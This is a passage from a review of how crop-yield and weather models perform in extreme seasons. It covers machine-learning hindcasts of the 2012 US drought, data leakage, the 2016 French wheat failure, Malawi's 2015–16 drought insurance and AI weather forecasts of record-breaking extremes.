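Both models were linear and used the same weather measures, so the gap comes from their coefficients, not from a lack of weather data. Losses may grow faster once the air is drier than in past seasons. If so, a line fitted to milder seasons would miss that part of the curve, which a line fitted to the severe season would get roughly right.

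But some of the 0.79 probably comes from geography, because almost every test county has a neighbour in the training data. The model can use humidity or past yields to roughly identify a region, such as southern Illinois, and reproduce the losses nearby without learning anything general about drought. Holding out all of Illinois and training on the other 2012 counties would be one way to test this, but the paper doesn't do it. The 0.79 is best treated as an upper limit, and a forecaster couldn't have used this method before harvest because it needs most of the harvest results.

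A much smaller sample from 2012 also helped. Gupta and colleagues gave the Lasso data from between 5 and 30 counties in the drought year, with extra weight, and got the best results with 20. Picking those 20 at random worked better than picking them to cover the full range of air dryness, which suggests that dry air alone doesn't determine the losses. They admit that finding the best number required harvest data from the test year. Still, the experiment gives some support for field surveys, since a few measurements from the current season can correct errors in coefficients estimated from historical data.

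### Extra weight and fewer inputs

Giving past bad years more weight did little to improve predictions. Extreme Lasso, which was meant to give large errors more weight, performed worst. TrAdaBoost.R2, which reduces the weight of old seasons unlike the ones of interest, had an R² of 0.40 in its basic form. Setting it to focus on the four earlier bad years as well as the five most recent seasons lowered the score to 0.37.

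Removing inputs helped more. A Lasso fitted to seasons before 2007 was used to find which weather measures mattered most in 2007–2011, and only two were kept, the dryness of the air and reference evapotranspiration. With these, TrAdaBoost.R2 reached 0.48, and adding the emphasis on bad years raised it to 0.49. The ordinary Lasso improved from 0.41 to 0.46. A model with fewer inputs has fewer chances to learn a chance correlation that fails in a drought. The random forest hardly improved (0.140 to 0.142), which is consistent with its main problem being something other than too many inputs.

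### The same R² in an ordinary year

In 2013, which the paper treats as a normal year, the Lasso's R² was 0.40, almost the same as in the drought, but its RMSE was 1.5 tonnes per hectare instead of 2.0. The improvement doesn't show in R² because R² measures errors relative to the spread of the yields. The drought ruined harvests in some counties and spared others, so the standard deviation of yields was 2.6 tonnes per hectare in 2012, compared with 1.9 in 2013. If the Lasso's RMSE had been as large in 2013 as in 2012, its R² would have been about −0.03.

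A similar R² in good and bad years is therefore poor evidence that a model predicts yields well in bad ones. VITA's R² was also nearly the same in both years (0.56 and 0.58), even though its RMSE fell from 1.7 to 1.3.

The table also contains two numbers that can't both be right if the test counties stayed the same. Cutting the Lasso's inputs to two raised its R² for 2013 from 0.40 to 0.50 but also raised its RMSE.

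### VITA and training on weather alone

Hasan, Roozbehani and Dahleh (2025) designed the transformer in *VITA* to take advantage of weather records, which are far more plentiful than harvest records. They first trained it on weather data from across the Americas, hiding 10 to 25 of 31 weather variables and having it estimate them from the rest. This required no harvest data and taught the network how variables such as humidity, radiation and temperature vary together.

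They then trained it to predict yields, using data from 763 Corn Belt counties. In this second stage, the model received six common weather variables over seven years, along with each county's previous six harvests, which stand in for soil quality and farming methods. For each test year, this stage used only data from the previous 15 years.

VITA's main result is an R² of 0.73 for maize, averaged over the five "most extreme years". But these were the years when the harvest differed most, in either direction, from the mean of the previous five years, and three of them were bumper years. The table compares VITA with T-BERT, a network of the same design trained without VITA's probabilistic component.

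| Year | Maize yield against previous five-year mean | R² of T-BERT | R² of VITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | −6% | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 2004 | +21% | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 2009 | +12% | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 2012 | −27% | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 2014 | +22% | 0.75 | 0.82 |

VITA's average is 0.81 for the three good years and 0.60 for the two bad ones, and the 2012 drought has the lowest score of all. VITA did beat T-BERT by a wide margin in 2012, so its advantage didn't vanish when it mattered. For soybeans in the same drought, though, T-BERT was slightly better, at 0.71 against 0.69. (Gupta and colleagues' higher figure for VITA on 2012 maize, 0.56, comes from a larger set of counties and a longer training period.)

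The headline score of 0.73 is a little optimistic because Hasan and colleagues tried 27 combinations of training settings, and 0.73 is the best score any of them achieved on the extreme years used for testing. A forecaster has to choose the settings before the yields are known. The average over all 27 was 0.70, still better than T-BERT's average of 0.65.

Second, the weather data for the first stage run from 1984 to 2022. They contain no harvests, so VITA couldn't have learned the 2012 yields from them, but they do include the weather of 2012 and the decade after it. By a strict definition, the test isn't a hindcast. A fair comparison would end the weather data in 2011 too.

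One experiment gives some idea of how much the weather training contributes. Without it, VITA's average R² for maize was about 0.47, and the results varied widely with the settings. Training on weather from Central and South America alone raised the average to 0.63. But the best setting scored 0.67 without any weather training and 0.66 with the foreign data, so for maize the foreign weather mostly prevented bad training runs and didn't improve the best ones. The VITA paper concludes that the network learns relationships between weather and crops that hold everywhere, which seems too strong given these scores. Weather from all the Americas did improve the best result, to 0.73.

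Hasan and colleagues also tested predictions using weather data only through the end of July, which is closer to how a forecaster works. In extreme years, the R² for maize fell only from 0.73 to 0.69, but for soybeans it fell from 0.72 to 0.56. Soybeans fill their pods in August, so much of what determines their yield hasn't happened by the end of July.

Gupta and colleagues tried to adapt VITA to the drought. Their version gives past extreme years more weight and directs the network towards weeks in which the air was about as dry as in the 2012 growing season. This uses the test year's weather to shape the model, which a forecaster could do only as the season unfolded. The paper's description also lists a training weight for 2012, which a held-out year shouldn't have, but its later list of settings gives weights only for 1988, 1993 and 2002. Their version's R² was 0.560, barely above the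 original's 0.559.

### How random splits inflate a score

When county harvests are split at random into training and test sets, a model that ignored the weather and copied the nearest county's harvest from the same year would still score well. It could not do this for a new season, because the training data would contain no harvests from that year.

Neighbouring years in a national yield series can leak information between training and test data, just as neighbouring counties can in county-level data. *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings?* (Fofanah, 2026) describes how an earlier version of its analysis of rice in Sierra Leone reached an R² of 0.96. That version assigned years to the training and test sets at random, so averages of recent yields carried information from one set to the other. It also used crop statistics from the year it was predicting,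 including the yield of all cereals. Rice makes up about nine-tenths of the country's cereal production, so that figure was close to the rice yield the model was meant to predict.

Fofanah then started again, using only the information available before each harvest's results. He trained on 2000–2017 to predict 2018, added 2018 to predict 2019, and so on through 2024. None of the models using past crop statistics beat the rule that each year's yield will equal the previous year's. That rule had an RMSE of 428 kilograms per hectare, while the models' ranged from 468 to 536.

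To guard against this problem, the standard procedure for the CY-Bench dataset of Paudel and colleagues holds out one whole year at a time, so a drought year is never split between the training and test data. But when the test year is 2012, the training data include 2013 and later, which a forecaster in 2012 would not have had. Paudel and colleagues also point out that consecutive years aren't fully independent, for instance because one season's crop affects the next through the rotation. For countries with long records, they suggest training only on earlier years, as Fofanah did.

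CY-Bench's software also averages its scores over all the test years, which can hide a model's failure in a drought year even when that year was properly held out. A model with an R² of 0.7 in 19 years and −1 in one drought year would still average 0.615.

How researchers split the data affects the finished model as well as its score, because they use test results to choose settings and inputs. In a 2023 paper, Sweet and colleagues fitted models to simulated crop harvests. The models they chose by holding out groups of similar conditions did better on new years and regions, and the explanations drawn from those models of what drove the yields were more plausible.

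### Good explanations from bad models

Developers often explain a model's predictions to win an adviser's trust. A common method, SHAP, calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction, so a display might show how much a dry May lowered the yield forecast. This describes how the model arrived at the forecast, but can't show whether the forecast is right.

Baatz (2025), in *Generalization and Feature Attribution in Machine Learning Models for Crop Yield*, trained random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network to predict winter wheat yields in German districts, using many different sets of weather inputs. One test used a random 10% of the harvests from 2000 to 2022. Another used all the harvests from 2004, a high-yield year, and 2018, a low-yield year, which Baatz had kept out of the training data.

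Every type of model had a positive R² on the random test, but many had a negative R² on the two held-out years, meaning that predicting the average yield would have been more accurate. These models did poorly even though later seasons were available for training. Predicting a season beyond the end of the record would be even harder.

Few of the models beat a simple baseline that used only each district's mean yield. A district with deep soil tends to outyield one with sandy soil in both wet and dry years, so a model can predict much of the difference between districts without any weather data. This is another reason to be careful with R² calculated across districts or counties. A farmer already knows whether the soil is good and wants to know how far this year's yield will depart from normal.

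The SHAP results looked credible whether or not a model had passed the test on held-out years. Random forests and boosted trees also largely agreed on which inputs mattered, so comparing the two wouldn't have exposed the problem. The results for failing models tended to show large effects for a few inputs, while those for better models usually showed small effects spread over many. An adviser might well prefer the failing models' explanations, since a single cause such as a dry spring is easier to act on than a long list of minor influences.

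SHAP can still be useful. Gupta and colleagues used it to choose their two weather measures, and the choice improved most of their predictions for 2012. But they tested that choice on a year the SHAP analysis hadn't covered.

### Moving a model to another region

Predicting yields in an unseen region takes a different skill from predicting them in an unseen year. Chakravarty (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Crop Yield Prediction*, tested both at once. He trained two neural networks on data from 2017–2021 and tested them on 2022, in every pairing of seven US farming regions. GNN-RNN shares information between neighbouring counties, and MMST-ViT combines weather with satellite images.

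GNN-RNN trained on the Heartland, the centre of the Corn Belt, predicted maize yields there in 2022 with an RMSE of 1.4 tonnes per hectare. In the Prairie Gateway, a hot, semi-arid region that includes much of Kansas, the same model's RMSE was 3.5 tonnes. A model trained on the Eastern Uplands had an RMSE of 6.1 tonnes in the Prairie Gateway, and even training on the Prairie Gateway's own earlier seasons left an RMSE of 2.7. MMST-ViT was usually worse, and many of the models had a negative R² in regions they weren't trained on.

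A GNN-RNN trained in the Mississippi Portal did transfer well to the Heartland, where it predicted maize yields almost as well as one trained there, with an error of 1.5 tonnes. Data from the Prairie Gateway transferred less well, with an error of 2.1 tonnes. The Prairie Gateway result is only weak evidence against using data from hot regions to prepare a model for hot years in cooler ones, because the test covers a single year and the Prairie Gateway and the Heartland differ in much more than temperature. For instance, Chakravarty points out that many Prairie Gateway farmers irrigate, which the weather inputs don't show.

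In a more realistic test, he trained each model on three regions together and compared its error in a fourth with that of the same model trained on the fourth region. For maize in the Northern Great Plains, training on the other regions raised GNN-RNN's error by 48% and MMST-ViT's by only 15%. MMST-ViT was nevertheless less accurate, with an error of 3.2 tonnes against 2.0 for GNN-RNN. Its error rose by a smaller percentage because it was already high when the model was trained on the Northern Great Plains.

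Chakravarty also tried to reproduce the results MMST-ViT's developers had published for four states. In his test, the model's error for maize was 17.6 bushels per acre, compared with the 10.0 they had reported. He suspects that the published description left out part of the set-up. Whatever the reason, a farm business can't assume that the software will perform as well on its own land as it did in published tests.

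### A failed harvest in ordinary weather

The models in all these tests predict yield mainly from weather, but yields sometimes fall for other reasons. Once Fofanah replaced the crop statistics with satellite rainfall and temperature data, his best model had an RMSE of 284 kilograms per hectare, a third lower than that of the last-year rule. But in 2018, when Sierra Leone's rice yield fell to 786 kilograms per hectare, the model predicted 1,391. The last-year rule predicted about 1,150, which was also far too high but closer.

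Fofanah attributes the collapse to disorganisation after the Ebola epidemic, poorer access to fertiliser and a shrinking rice area. Rainfall was not unusual enough to explain it, so a check for unfamiliar weather would have given no warning, and more rainfall data would not have helped. In 2020–2022, yields reached record levels despite below-average rain, probably because farmers had more inputs.

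The evidence is thin because the test consists of seven predictions. Only 14 of the 25 annual yields are official figures, and the yields for 2022–2024 are FAO estimates. Fofanah suggests that the government could warn of poor harvests in early July, because May and June rainfall was the most important input in his SHAP analysis. But the model that scored well also used rainfall up to October, so a July version still needs its own test. He also recommends monitoring fertiliser supplies and planted area alongside rainfall, which addresses what went wrong in 2018.

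### Simulations and hybrids

Process-based models, a possible remedy for droughts outside the training range, have a weak record in extreme years. Schewe and colleagues (2019) tested global simulation models on the European heatwave and drought of 2003, and most of the crop models underestimated how extreme the damage was. Yield Prophet's forecast at Hart in 2024 was wrong despite local data.

It is hard to say whether process-based simulations do better or worse than learned models in such years, because the studies use different crops, regions and measures of success. Chakravarty lists the lack of a process-based comparison as a limitation of his tests, and Baatz compared only learned models. Paudel and colleagues note that process-based models are difficult to apply to many regions at once because they need many parameters that are hard to estimate.

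Gupta and colleagues describe a hybrid approach by Shahhosseini and others, who ran a crop simulation for the Corn Belt and gave its estimates of soil water, growth stages and leaf cover to machine-learning models as additional inputs. The yield predictions became more accurate.

But a hybrid model's gain in overall accuracy comes mostly from ordinary seasons and may not carry over to a drought, when the learned part may still have to extrapolate from the simulation's output. Baatz recommends hybrids, and Chakravarty suggests combining learned models with biological limits on yield, but neither tested the idea. The failure of purely learned models doesn't show that adding a simulation would fix them, especially since simulations have also underestimated extreme losses.

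Researchers could test this on the 2012 drought by fitting a hybrid and its weather-only counterpart to harvests from 1980 to 2011, running both on the 2012 weather, and comparing their errors with each other and with VITA's error of 1.7 tonnes per hectare. If the hybrid were more accurate only in 2013, its advantage would be of little use to a grower in a drought.

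## Forecasts and insurance payouts that missed a real crop failure

People who run hindcasts already know how the season ended, but officials publish forecasts before harvest and governments buy crop insurance before sowing. When such a forecast or contract fails badly enough, researchers sometimes investigate what it lacked.

### The French wheat harvest of 2016

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre forecasts crop yields in its monthly MARS bulletin, using past climate, short-term weather forecasts and simulations of crop growth. Just before the 2016 harvest, it forecast a French wheat yield of 7.23 tonnes per hectare, close to the average of the previous five years. The actual yield was 5.4 tonnes, the lowest since 1986, according to Ben-Ari (2020), in *Climate Extremes and Their Implications for Impact and Risk Assessment*. The forecast was about a third too high, and no other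 public forecasting system predicted the size of the loss either.

Ben-Ari, Boé and colleagues (2018) studied the 27 departments that grow about two-thirds of France's wheat. Yields there fell 27.7% below trend on average, and the loss in individual departments ranged from 17% to 45%. The worst earlier average loss since 1959 was about 16%, in the drought year of 1976.

Human experts did little better than the forecasting systems. Some regional experts worried about flooded soils in the Seine basin and leaf diseases, but most expected a near-average crop until the harvest was under way in mid-July. Ben-Ari and colleagues suggest this may have been because the wheat had grown unusually well by the end of winter and the experts trusted fungicides to control the diseases. The first sign of trouble was a map of yields that farmers had posted on Twitter during the harvest.

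The weather had been strange since the previous autumn. December 2015 was the warmest December in all 27 departments, in a record going back to 1958. May 2016 was the wettest May, with 4.39 mm of rain a day, and June had the least sunshine of any June. The spring as a whole was less unusual, because similar springs occurred in 1983, 2000 and 2012. But no spring this wet had followed an autumn this warm, so the season was an unprecedented compound event. The closest match was 2007, another year of heavy wheat losses.

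### A model that finds the failure afterwards

Ben-Ari and colleagues then looked for a statistical model that could pick out the bad years from their weather. They called a loss of more than 10% severe and a loss of more than 15% extreme, and fitted a separate model to each. Their method, logistic regression, works with the odds of a loss, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Reduced to the two most interesting inputs, the model is

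log(odds of loss) = a + b × cool December days + c × spring rain + d × cool December days × spring rain

A cool day has a maximum temperature between 0 and 10°C, the range that counts towards wheat's vernalization. The last term is an interaction that allows a mild December to do more harm before a wet spring than before an average one. The full models also include November rain and June minimum temperatures.

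The estimated chances of a severe loss are:

| | 20 cool days in December | 10 cool days in December |
|---|---|---|
| Average spring | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Wet spring (one standard deviation above normal) | 0.20 | 0.51 |

In an average spring, halving the number of cool days raises the odds of severe loss from 0.14 to 0.25, a factor of 1.8. Without an interaction, the same factor would raise the chance of severe loss in a wet spring from 0.20 to 0.31, but the model's estimate is 0.51.

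To test whether such a model could have predicted the 2016 failure, Ben-Ari and colleagues refitted it using only the harvests up to 2015. The refitted model put the odds of an extreme loss in 2016 at 35 times the usual level. But this result depends on hindsight, because the model's inputs had been chosen from the weather that was extreme in 2016. Inputs chosen because they were unusual in a disaster year will usually seem to predict that disaster, even when the model is fitted without that year's harvest.

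A forecaster in 2015 would have had little reason to single out December weather. The study's seven weather variables over the ten months from October to July give 70 monthly measures and 2,415 possible pairs of them, with only 57 past seasons of data for choosing among them. Ben-Ari and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that 2016 was valuable because it showed that late autumn matters. The model also uses rainfall from April to July, so a forecaster would not have had all its inputs until the harvest was under way.

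An earlier test shows how hard such losses were to predict with the tools of the time. In *Identifying indicators for extreme wheat and maize yield losses*, Ben Ari (2016) checked how well various indicators, including several that the MARS forecasters use, separated abnormally bad harvests from the rest. The test covered wheat and unirrigated maize in France and Spain from 1976 to 2013. No indicator did well for both crops in both countries, and monthly temperature or rainfall alone often did as well as a crop model that combined the two. But the test assessed each indicator separately, so it couldn't have revealed a danger that arises mainly when a mild December precedes a wet spring.

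The probabilities for 2016 are also inconsistent with each other. With that year left out of the fitting, the average estimate was 0.46 for a severe loss (more than 10%) and 0.71 for an extreme one (more than 15%). An extreme loss can't be more likely than a severe one, because every loss of more than 15% is also a loss of more than 10%. The two figures probably weren't swapped, since 0.46 is too low to match the odds reported for an extreme loss. The contradiction more likely arose because the two models were fitted separately, with nothing to keep their estimates consistent. A single model for all grades of loss, such as an ordered logistic regression, would avoid it.

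The model for extreme losses also had few examples to learn from. Before 2016, only about 8% of the departments' harvests were that bad, and at least half the departments had such losses in only two seasons, 1976 and 2003, both years of drought and heat. It's reasonable to conclude from both models that the risk in 2016 was well above normal, but neither percentage is very reliable.

### What the rain and cloud did to the wheat

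The regression shows which weather accompanied past losses, but not how that weather damaged the crop. To study the damage, Nóia Júnior, Deswarte and colleagues (2023), in *The extreme 2016 wheat yield failure in France*, used field trials from eight research stations between 2014 and 2019. Wheat yield is the number of grains multiplied by their average weight. When wheat sets fewer grains, it usually fills them better, which makes up for some of the loss. In 2016, however, the plots had up to 40% fewer grains, and the grains were up to 30% lighter. A field with the largest loss of each kind would yield 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of a normal crop.

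Much of the damage depended on when the wheat flowered. Cool weather in early spring had delayed flowering by a few days, into a wet period that included 54 hours of almost uninterrupted heavy rain. The variety Rubisko set 45% fewer grains than usual at the worst-hit station, but only 13% fewer at the station with the smallest yield loss. There, a variety that flowered earlier lost even less.

To divide the loss among its causes, Nóia Júnior and colleagues fitted 1,000 regression models to the grain numbers and weights. They then replaced the 2016 conditions, such as sunlight, one at a time with values from another year. Each condition's contribution was the resulting change in the predicted harvest.

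| Cause | Share of the 2016 yield loss |
|---|---|
| Low light around flowering | 31% |
| Waterlogged soil during grain filling | 26% |
| Heavy rain at flowering | 19% |
| Leaf diseases | 11% |
| Ear blight | 10% |
| Unexplained | 3% |

These shares are less precise than they look. Heavy rain and thick cloud came together, so a regression can't cleanly separate their effects. All the evidence on the failure itself also comes from eight places in one season. As a partial check, the researchers estimated the effect of low light with a process-based crop model, and the results were consistent.

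The same crop model, a wheat version of DSSAT, overestimated the 2016 harvest. It had no equations for oxygen shortage in wet soil, rain damage to flowers, or disease. In the table, these causes account for 66% of the loss, so a forecaster using this model would have missed about that much even with perfect weather data.

The division of causes also raises doubts about the role of the mild December. Ben-Ari and colleagues think it unlikely that a lack of cold explains the loss by itself, because French wheat varieties had received enough cold by the end of winter, and spring varieties, which need none, also lost about 20%. They suggest that the warmth let fungi and other parasites build up and then spread in the wet spring. But the two disease categories make up only 21% of the loss. If the shares from the trials hold for the whole region, yields would still have been about 22% below trend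 without any disease damage. A cold December might therefore have made little difference to whether 2016 was a disaster, even though December weather is one of the model's most important inputs. The mild December could still have reduced yields in some other way, but forecasters should be wary of relying on December weather until it has been tested on more seasons.

### Malawi's drought insurance in 2015–16

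In 2015 the government of Malawi bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that insures governments through an affiliated company. As with the pasture insurance for American ranchers, payment depends on an index rather than an inspection of the damage. A model called Africa RiskView estimates rainfall from satellite data and compares it with the water needs of a reference crop. It then uses any shortfall to estimate how many people are affected and how much it would cost to help them.

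Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million for its insurance, according to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), written for the charity ActionAid. The policy would pay up to $30 million if the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people were affected and that helping them would cost more than $58.58 million.

A severe drought then hit almost every district in Malawi. In May 2016, a committee including the government and UN agencies estimated that 6.5 million people needed food aid. The model's estimate was 20,594, all in two central districts, although the south was worst affected. Malawi was due no insurance payout based on the model's estimate.

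The committee's food assessment exposed the error, and African Risk Capacity (2016) describes the search for its cause. The satellite rainfall agreed with Malawi's rain gauges, so the weather data were not the problem. The agency then commissioned a research centre at the Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources to survey households and hold discussions with farmers. Many farmers had switched to maize that ripens in 90 days, while the model assumed varieties that take 120–140 days. Reeves puts the share of the faster maize at 60%. A government official quoted in The Nation's *Malawi to receive K6bn drought insurance payout* gave the same explanation.

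An example with invented numbers shows why the maize variety matters. Suppose maize needs 40 mm of water in every ten-day period, and the soil stores none. The rains meet this need for five periods, fail for four, and return for another four. A 90-day variety gets enough water in five of its nine periods, or 56% of what it needs. A 130-day variety is still growing when the rain returns, so it gets enough in nine of 13 periods, or 69%. In the same season, an index that triggers a payout below 60% would do so only for the 90-day variety. The real season was similar in this respect. The broadcaster VOA reported that long-cycle maize, the kind in the contract, survived the drought.

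With the corrected maize variety, the model estimated that about 2 million people were affected, and Malawi became entitled to $8.1 million. African Risk Capacity maintains that the model worked as designed and that only the information about farming was out of date. Reeves thinks the faults were more fundamental. ActionAid opposes this kind of insurance, so its criticism isn't neutral, but several of Reeves's points come from African Risk Capacity's own presentation to officials.

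The model compared the season's rain with the median of only the previous five seasons, most of which had been dry. Suppose rainfall in those five seasons was 60, 65, 70, 90 and 95% of the long-term average. The median is 70%, so another season at 70% would count as normal. Against the actual five-season median, rainfall was below normal in only two districts. The model also ignored the extra water that crops lose in high temperatures, and it assumed that maize sown after 20 mm of rain in ten days would grow even if a dry spell followed immediately.

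According to Reeves, African Risk Capacity had tried the faster maize in an earlier analysis, and the count rose but still didn't reach the threshold. The final result must therefore also have depended on how much of the faster maize the model assumed, or on some other change. African Risk Capacity's interim analysis suggested that the mistake might have happened because the people adapting the model to Malawi had concentrated on matching past droughts instead of current farming. Because the model matched past droughts well, it was harder to see that one of its assumptions no longer held.

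The corrected count was still less than a third of the official 6.5 million. Part of this gap is legitimate, because the model is meant to isolate the effect of one season's drought, while the official figure could include people still suffering from earlier droughts and floods or unable to afford food. But the size of the gap makes African Risk Capacity's claim that the corrected model gave "a reasonable representation of the situation on the ground" seem generous.

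The money was also late. Malawi's plan for the insurance had assumed a payout in May 2016, so that food distribution could start by August. African Risk Capacity announced the payout in November, and the money arrived in January 2017. The payout covered about 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of the drought response. Kramer, Rusconi and Glauber (2020), in *Five Years of Regional Risk Pooling*, note that no procedure existed for such a case. The reinsurers, who insure African Risk Capacity itself, didn't cover the payout because their contracts used the original model settings.

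It is hard to tell how often the model makes errors of this size. Kramer and colleagues compared its estimated response costs with actual costs in each country. The two were fairly closely correlated in Burkina Faso, Senegal and Zimbabwe, but in many other cases the correlation was low or very uncertain. Ghana had only one year of actual costs to compare.

A simple precaution is to vary the model's assumptions before signing a contract and see whether the payout changes. GFDRR (2017), a disaster-risk programme at the World Bank, ran such tests on Africa RiskView after the error, including for maize in Malawi. Running the model on past seasons with both 90-day and 130-day maize might have shown how much the payout depended on which type farmers were growing, something any farmer could have told them. Malawi didn't renew the policy for 2016–17, but it has since rejoined the scheme, according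 to Capacity4dev, a European Commission website.

An earlier four-year index insurance scheme in Malawi had a different problem. It used a drought index averaged over the whole country, and it never paid out, despite droughts, because good rain in one region always offset the lack of it in another.

### The US maize forecasts of 2012

The US Department of Agriculture's (USDA) first forecast for the 2012 maize crop was also far too high, but the agency corrected most of the error well before harvest ended. It publishes national maize forecasts every month in the *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates*.

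| Published | Bushels per acre | Tonnes per hectare | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 166.0 | 10.42 | Long-term trend, raised for early planting |
| June | 166.0 | 10.42 | Unchanged |
| July | 146.0 | 9.16 | Lowered for heat and drought |
| August | 123.4 | 7.75 | Farmer surveys and field counts |
| September | 122.8 | 7.71 | Farmer surveys and field counts |
| October | 122.0 | 7.66 | Farmer surveys and field counts |
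| November | 122.3 | 7.68 | Farmer surveys and field counts |
| January 2013 | 123.4 | 7.75 | Estimate after harvest |

The May 2012 forecast was 2 bushels above the trend because farmers had planted unusually early. Early planting usually lets maize flower before the worst heat, but that year the adjustment for it made the forecast less accurate.

By early July, the drought was obvious and USDA cut its forecast by 20 bushels. This still left it 18% above the January estimate. In August the basis of the forecast changed. USDA asked farmers what they expected to harvest, and in the main maize states its field workers counted plants and ears in small plots laid out in randomly selected fields. The yield can then be estimated as

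yield = ears per hectare × grain weight per ear

Most ears have formed by August, but the grain is still filling, so USDA has to estimate its final weight partly from earlier seasons. Even a field count therefore relies somewhat on past data, but much less than a trend does, because the number of ears already reflects the season's effect on the crop.

The August forecast was 22.6 bushels lower than July's and identical to the January estimate. The exact match was luck, since the figure moved slightly in the months between. The surveys also don't deserve credit for the whole correction. July was extremely hot, much of the maize was pollinating, and the July forecast came out before most of that month's weather had happened. A weather-based model rerun in August would therefore have dropped too, though we can't tell from the monthly figures by how much. One reason to think the surveys added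 something is that machine-learning hindcasts of 2012 made large errors even with the whole season's weather.

The French forecast just before harvest was 34% too high, the same error as in USDA's May forecast, before the drought had begun to damage the crop.

### Which remedy would have worked where

Each forecast lacked something different, and the missing information became available at different times.

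| Case | What was missing | When forecasters could have had it |
|---|---|---|
| France, statistical forecasts | A variable: December warmth combined with spring rain | The weather by harvest, but its apparent importance only afterwards |
| France, crop models | Processes: waterlogging, damage to flowers, disease | Before the season |
| Malawi | A fact about local practice: how fast the maize ripens | Before sowing |
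| United States, May to July | A current observation of the crop | By early August |

The American remedy would have worked less well in France. In the French trials in 2016, the number of ears and the total growth at flowering were within about 10% of normal. Anyone counting ears in late May would have found a healthy crop, which fits the experts' optimism. The damage was to the number and weight of the grains, so a useful count would have had to include the grains and wait until June or July. Forecasters could at least have used France's monthly plant health bulletins, which Ben-Ari and colleagues recommend alongside measurements of flooding.

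Adding the missing processes to a crop model is a more general remedy for wet years, since it doesn't depend on the same combination of monthly conditions recurring. But a waterlogging equation requires data on how well each soil drains and how deep the roots go, and a disease equation requires data on which varieties farmers have sown and what they have sprayed. If those inputs are out of date, the improved model can fail even if its equations are sound, as the Malawian model did when it assumed the wrong crop.

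A check for unfamiliar weather would have given a warning in France, where December was the warmest on record and May the wettest. But forecasters couldn't have learned from it how much yield would be lost, or even that a warm December was bad for wheat. In Malawi, the check would have missed the error because it concerned the seed rather than the weather.

Better information was also harder to act on in Malawi than at USDA, which simply published a lower number when the August surveys came in. The count of 6.5 million hungry people was available in the month Malawi expected its payout, but the contract paid only on the model's count. To change that, African Risk Capacity had to investigate, correct the model and amend the policy, and the insurance company's members, including the other insured governments, had to approve the change.

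## How well AI weather forecasts handle record-breaking weather

Most of the yield hindcasts used the actual weather, but a farmer deciding whether to irrigate or sow has only a forecast. For decades, forecasts came from physics-based models, which solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on past weather. Its developers give it the state of the atmosphere at one moment and adjust it until its output is close to the state six hours later. To forecast ten days ahead, the model runs 40 times in a row, with each output becoming the next input.

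Most of these models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), usually using data from 1979 onward. They run in minutes on a single graphics processor, and their average errors are now often smaller than those of physics-based models. But a purely learned model does not have to obey conservation of energy or any other physical law, so it could fail outside its training range, as learned yield models do.

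Errors in a weather forecast carry over into the farm advice based on it. In the earlier irrigation example, a heatwave raised reference evapotranspiration from 0.20 to 0.30 inches a day, and the crop needed water after four and a half days. If the forecast included only half of that rise, the tool would schedule irrigation after 5.4 days, nearly a day too late.

### Records in 2018 and 2020

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The researchers divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, the records to beat were the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Monthly records suit farming because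 a temperature that is harmless in July can ruin a crop in May.

Readings in 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. With two readings a day, about one reading in 1,100 broke a heat record, so heat records hardly affect a model's average score. The counts also exaggerate the amount of evidence, since one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells.

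Across all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it is for), and all three AI models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days. The pattern was the same in 2018.

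The AI forecasts were generally too cool during record heat and too warm during record cold. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a soft cap on forecasts near the most extreme values in the training data. The AI models also forecast too few records and tended to miss the same ones, so averaging all three would probably give a farm service little protection against missed records.

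If forecasts are judged only on days when a record fell, someone who predicted record heat every day would score well despite being useless on other days. This problem is known as the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported errors over all days, and compared the share of forecast records that occurred with the share of actual records that the models had forecast. In another test, they selected cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES kept its advantage on records in these tests.

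The study covers only two years, and it tests only older AI models that give a single forecast without probabilities. It also leaves out rainfall, because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases.

### What a single forecast can show

Two preprints from October 2026 dispute the idea of a cap: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues). Both point out that a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes.

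Suppose five temperatures are equally likely on Friday: 36, 37, 38, 39 and 40°C. The best forecast by expected squared error is the average, 38°C. If the local record is 38.5°C, only 39 and 40°C would break it, and the forecast would then be 1 or 2°C too low. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though 38°C was the best single forecast. Growing errors are therefore weak evidence that a model's forecasts are capped.

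This argument doesn't explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single run of a physics-based model, so it is more like picking one of the five temperatures than averaging them. On the Fridays when the record is broken, a random pick has an RMSE of 2.1 degrees, while the constant forecast of 38°C has an RMSE of 1.6. Even on record days, a single run should have larger errors than a good average unless it has better information or a warm bias, or benefits from the way it is scored. Wessel and colleagues attribute HRES's smaller errors to the fact that a single run isn't pulled towards the average, but that can't be the whole explanation. They also found that HRES was above the average of ECMWF's multiple runs in more than 80% of record cases, whereas a random pick would be above it about half the time.

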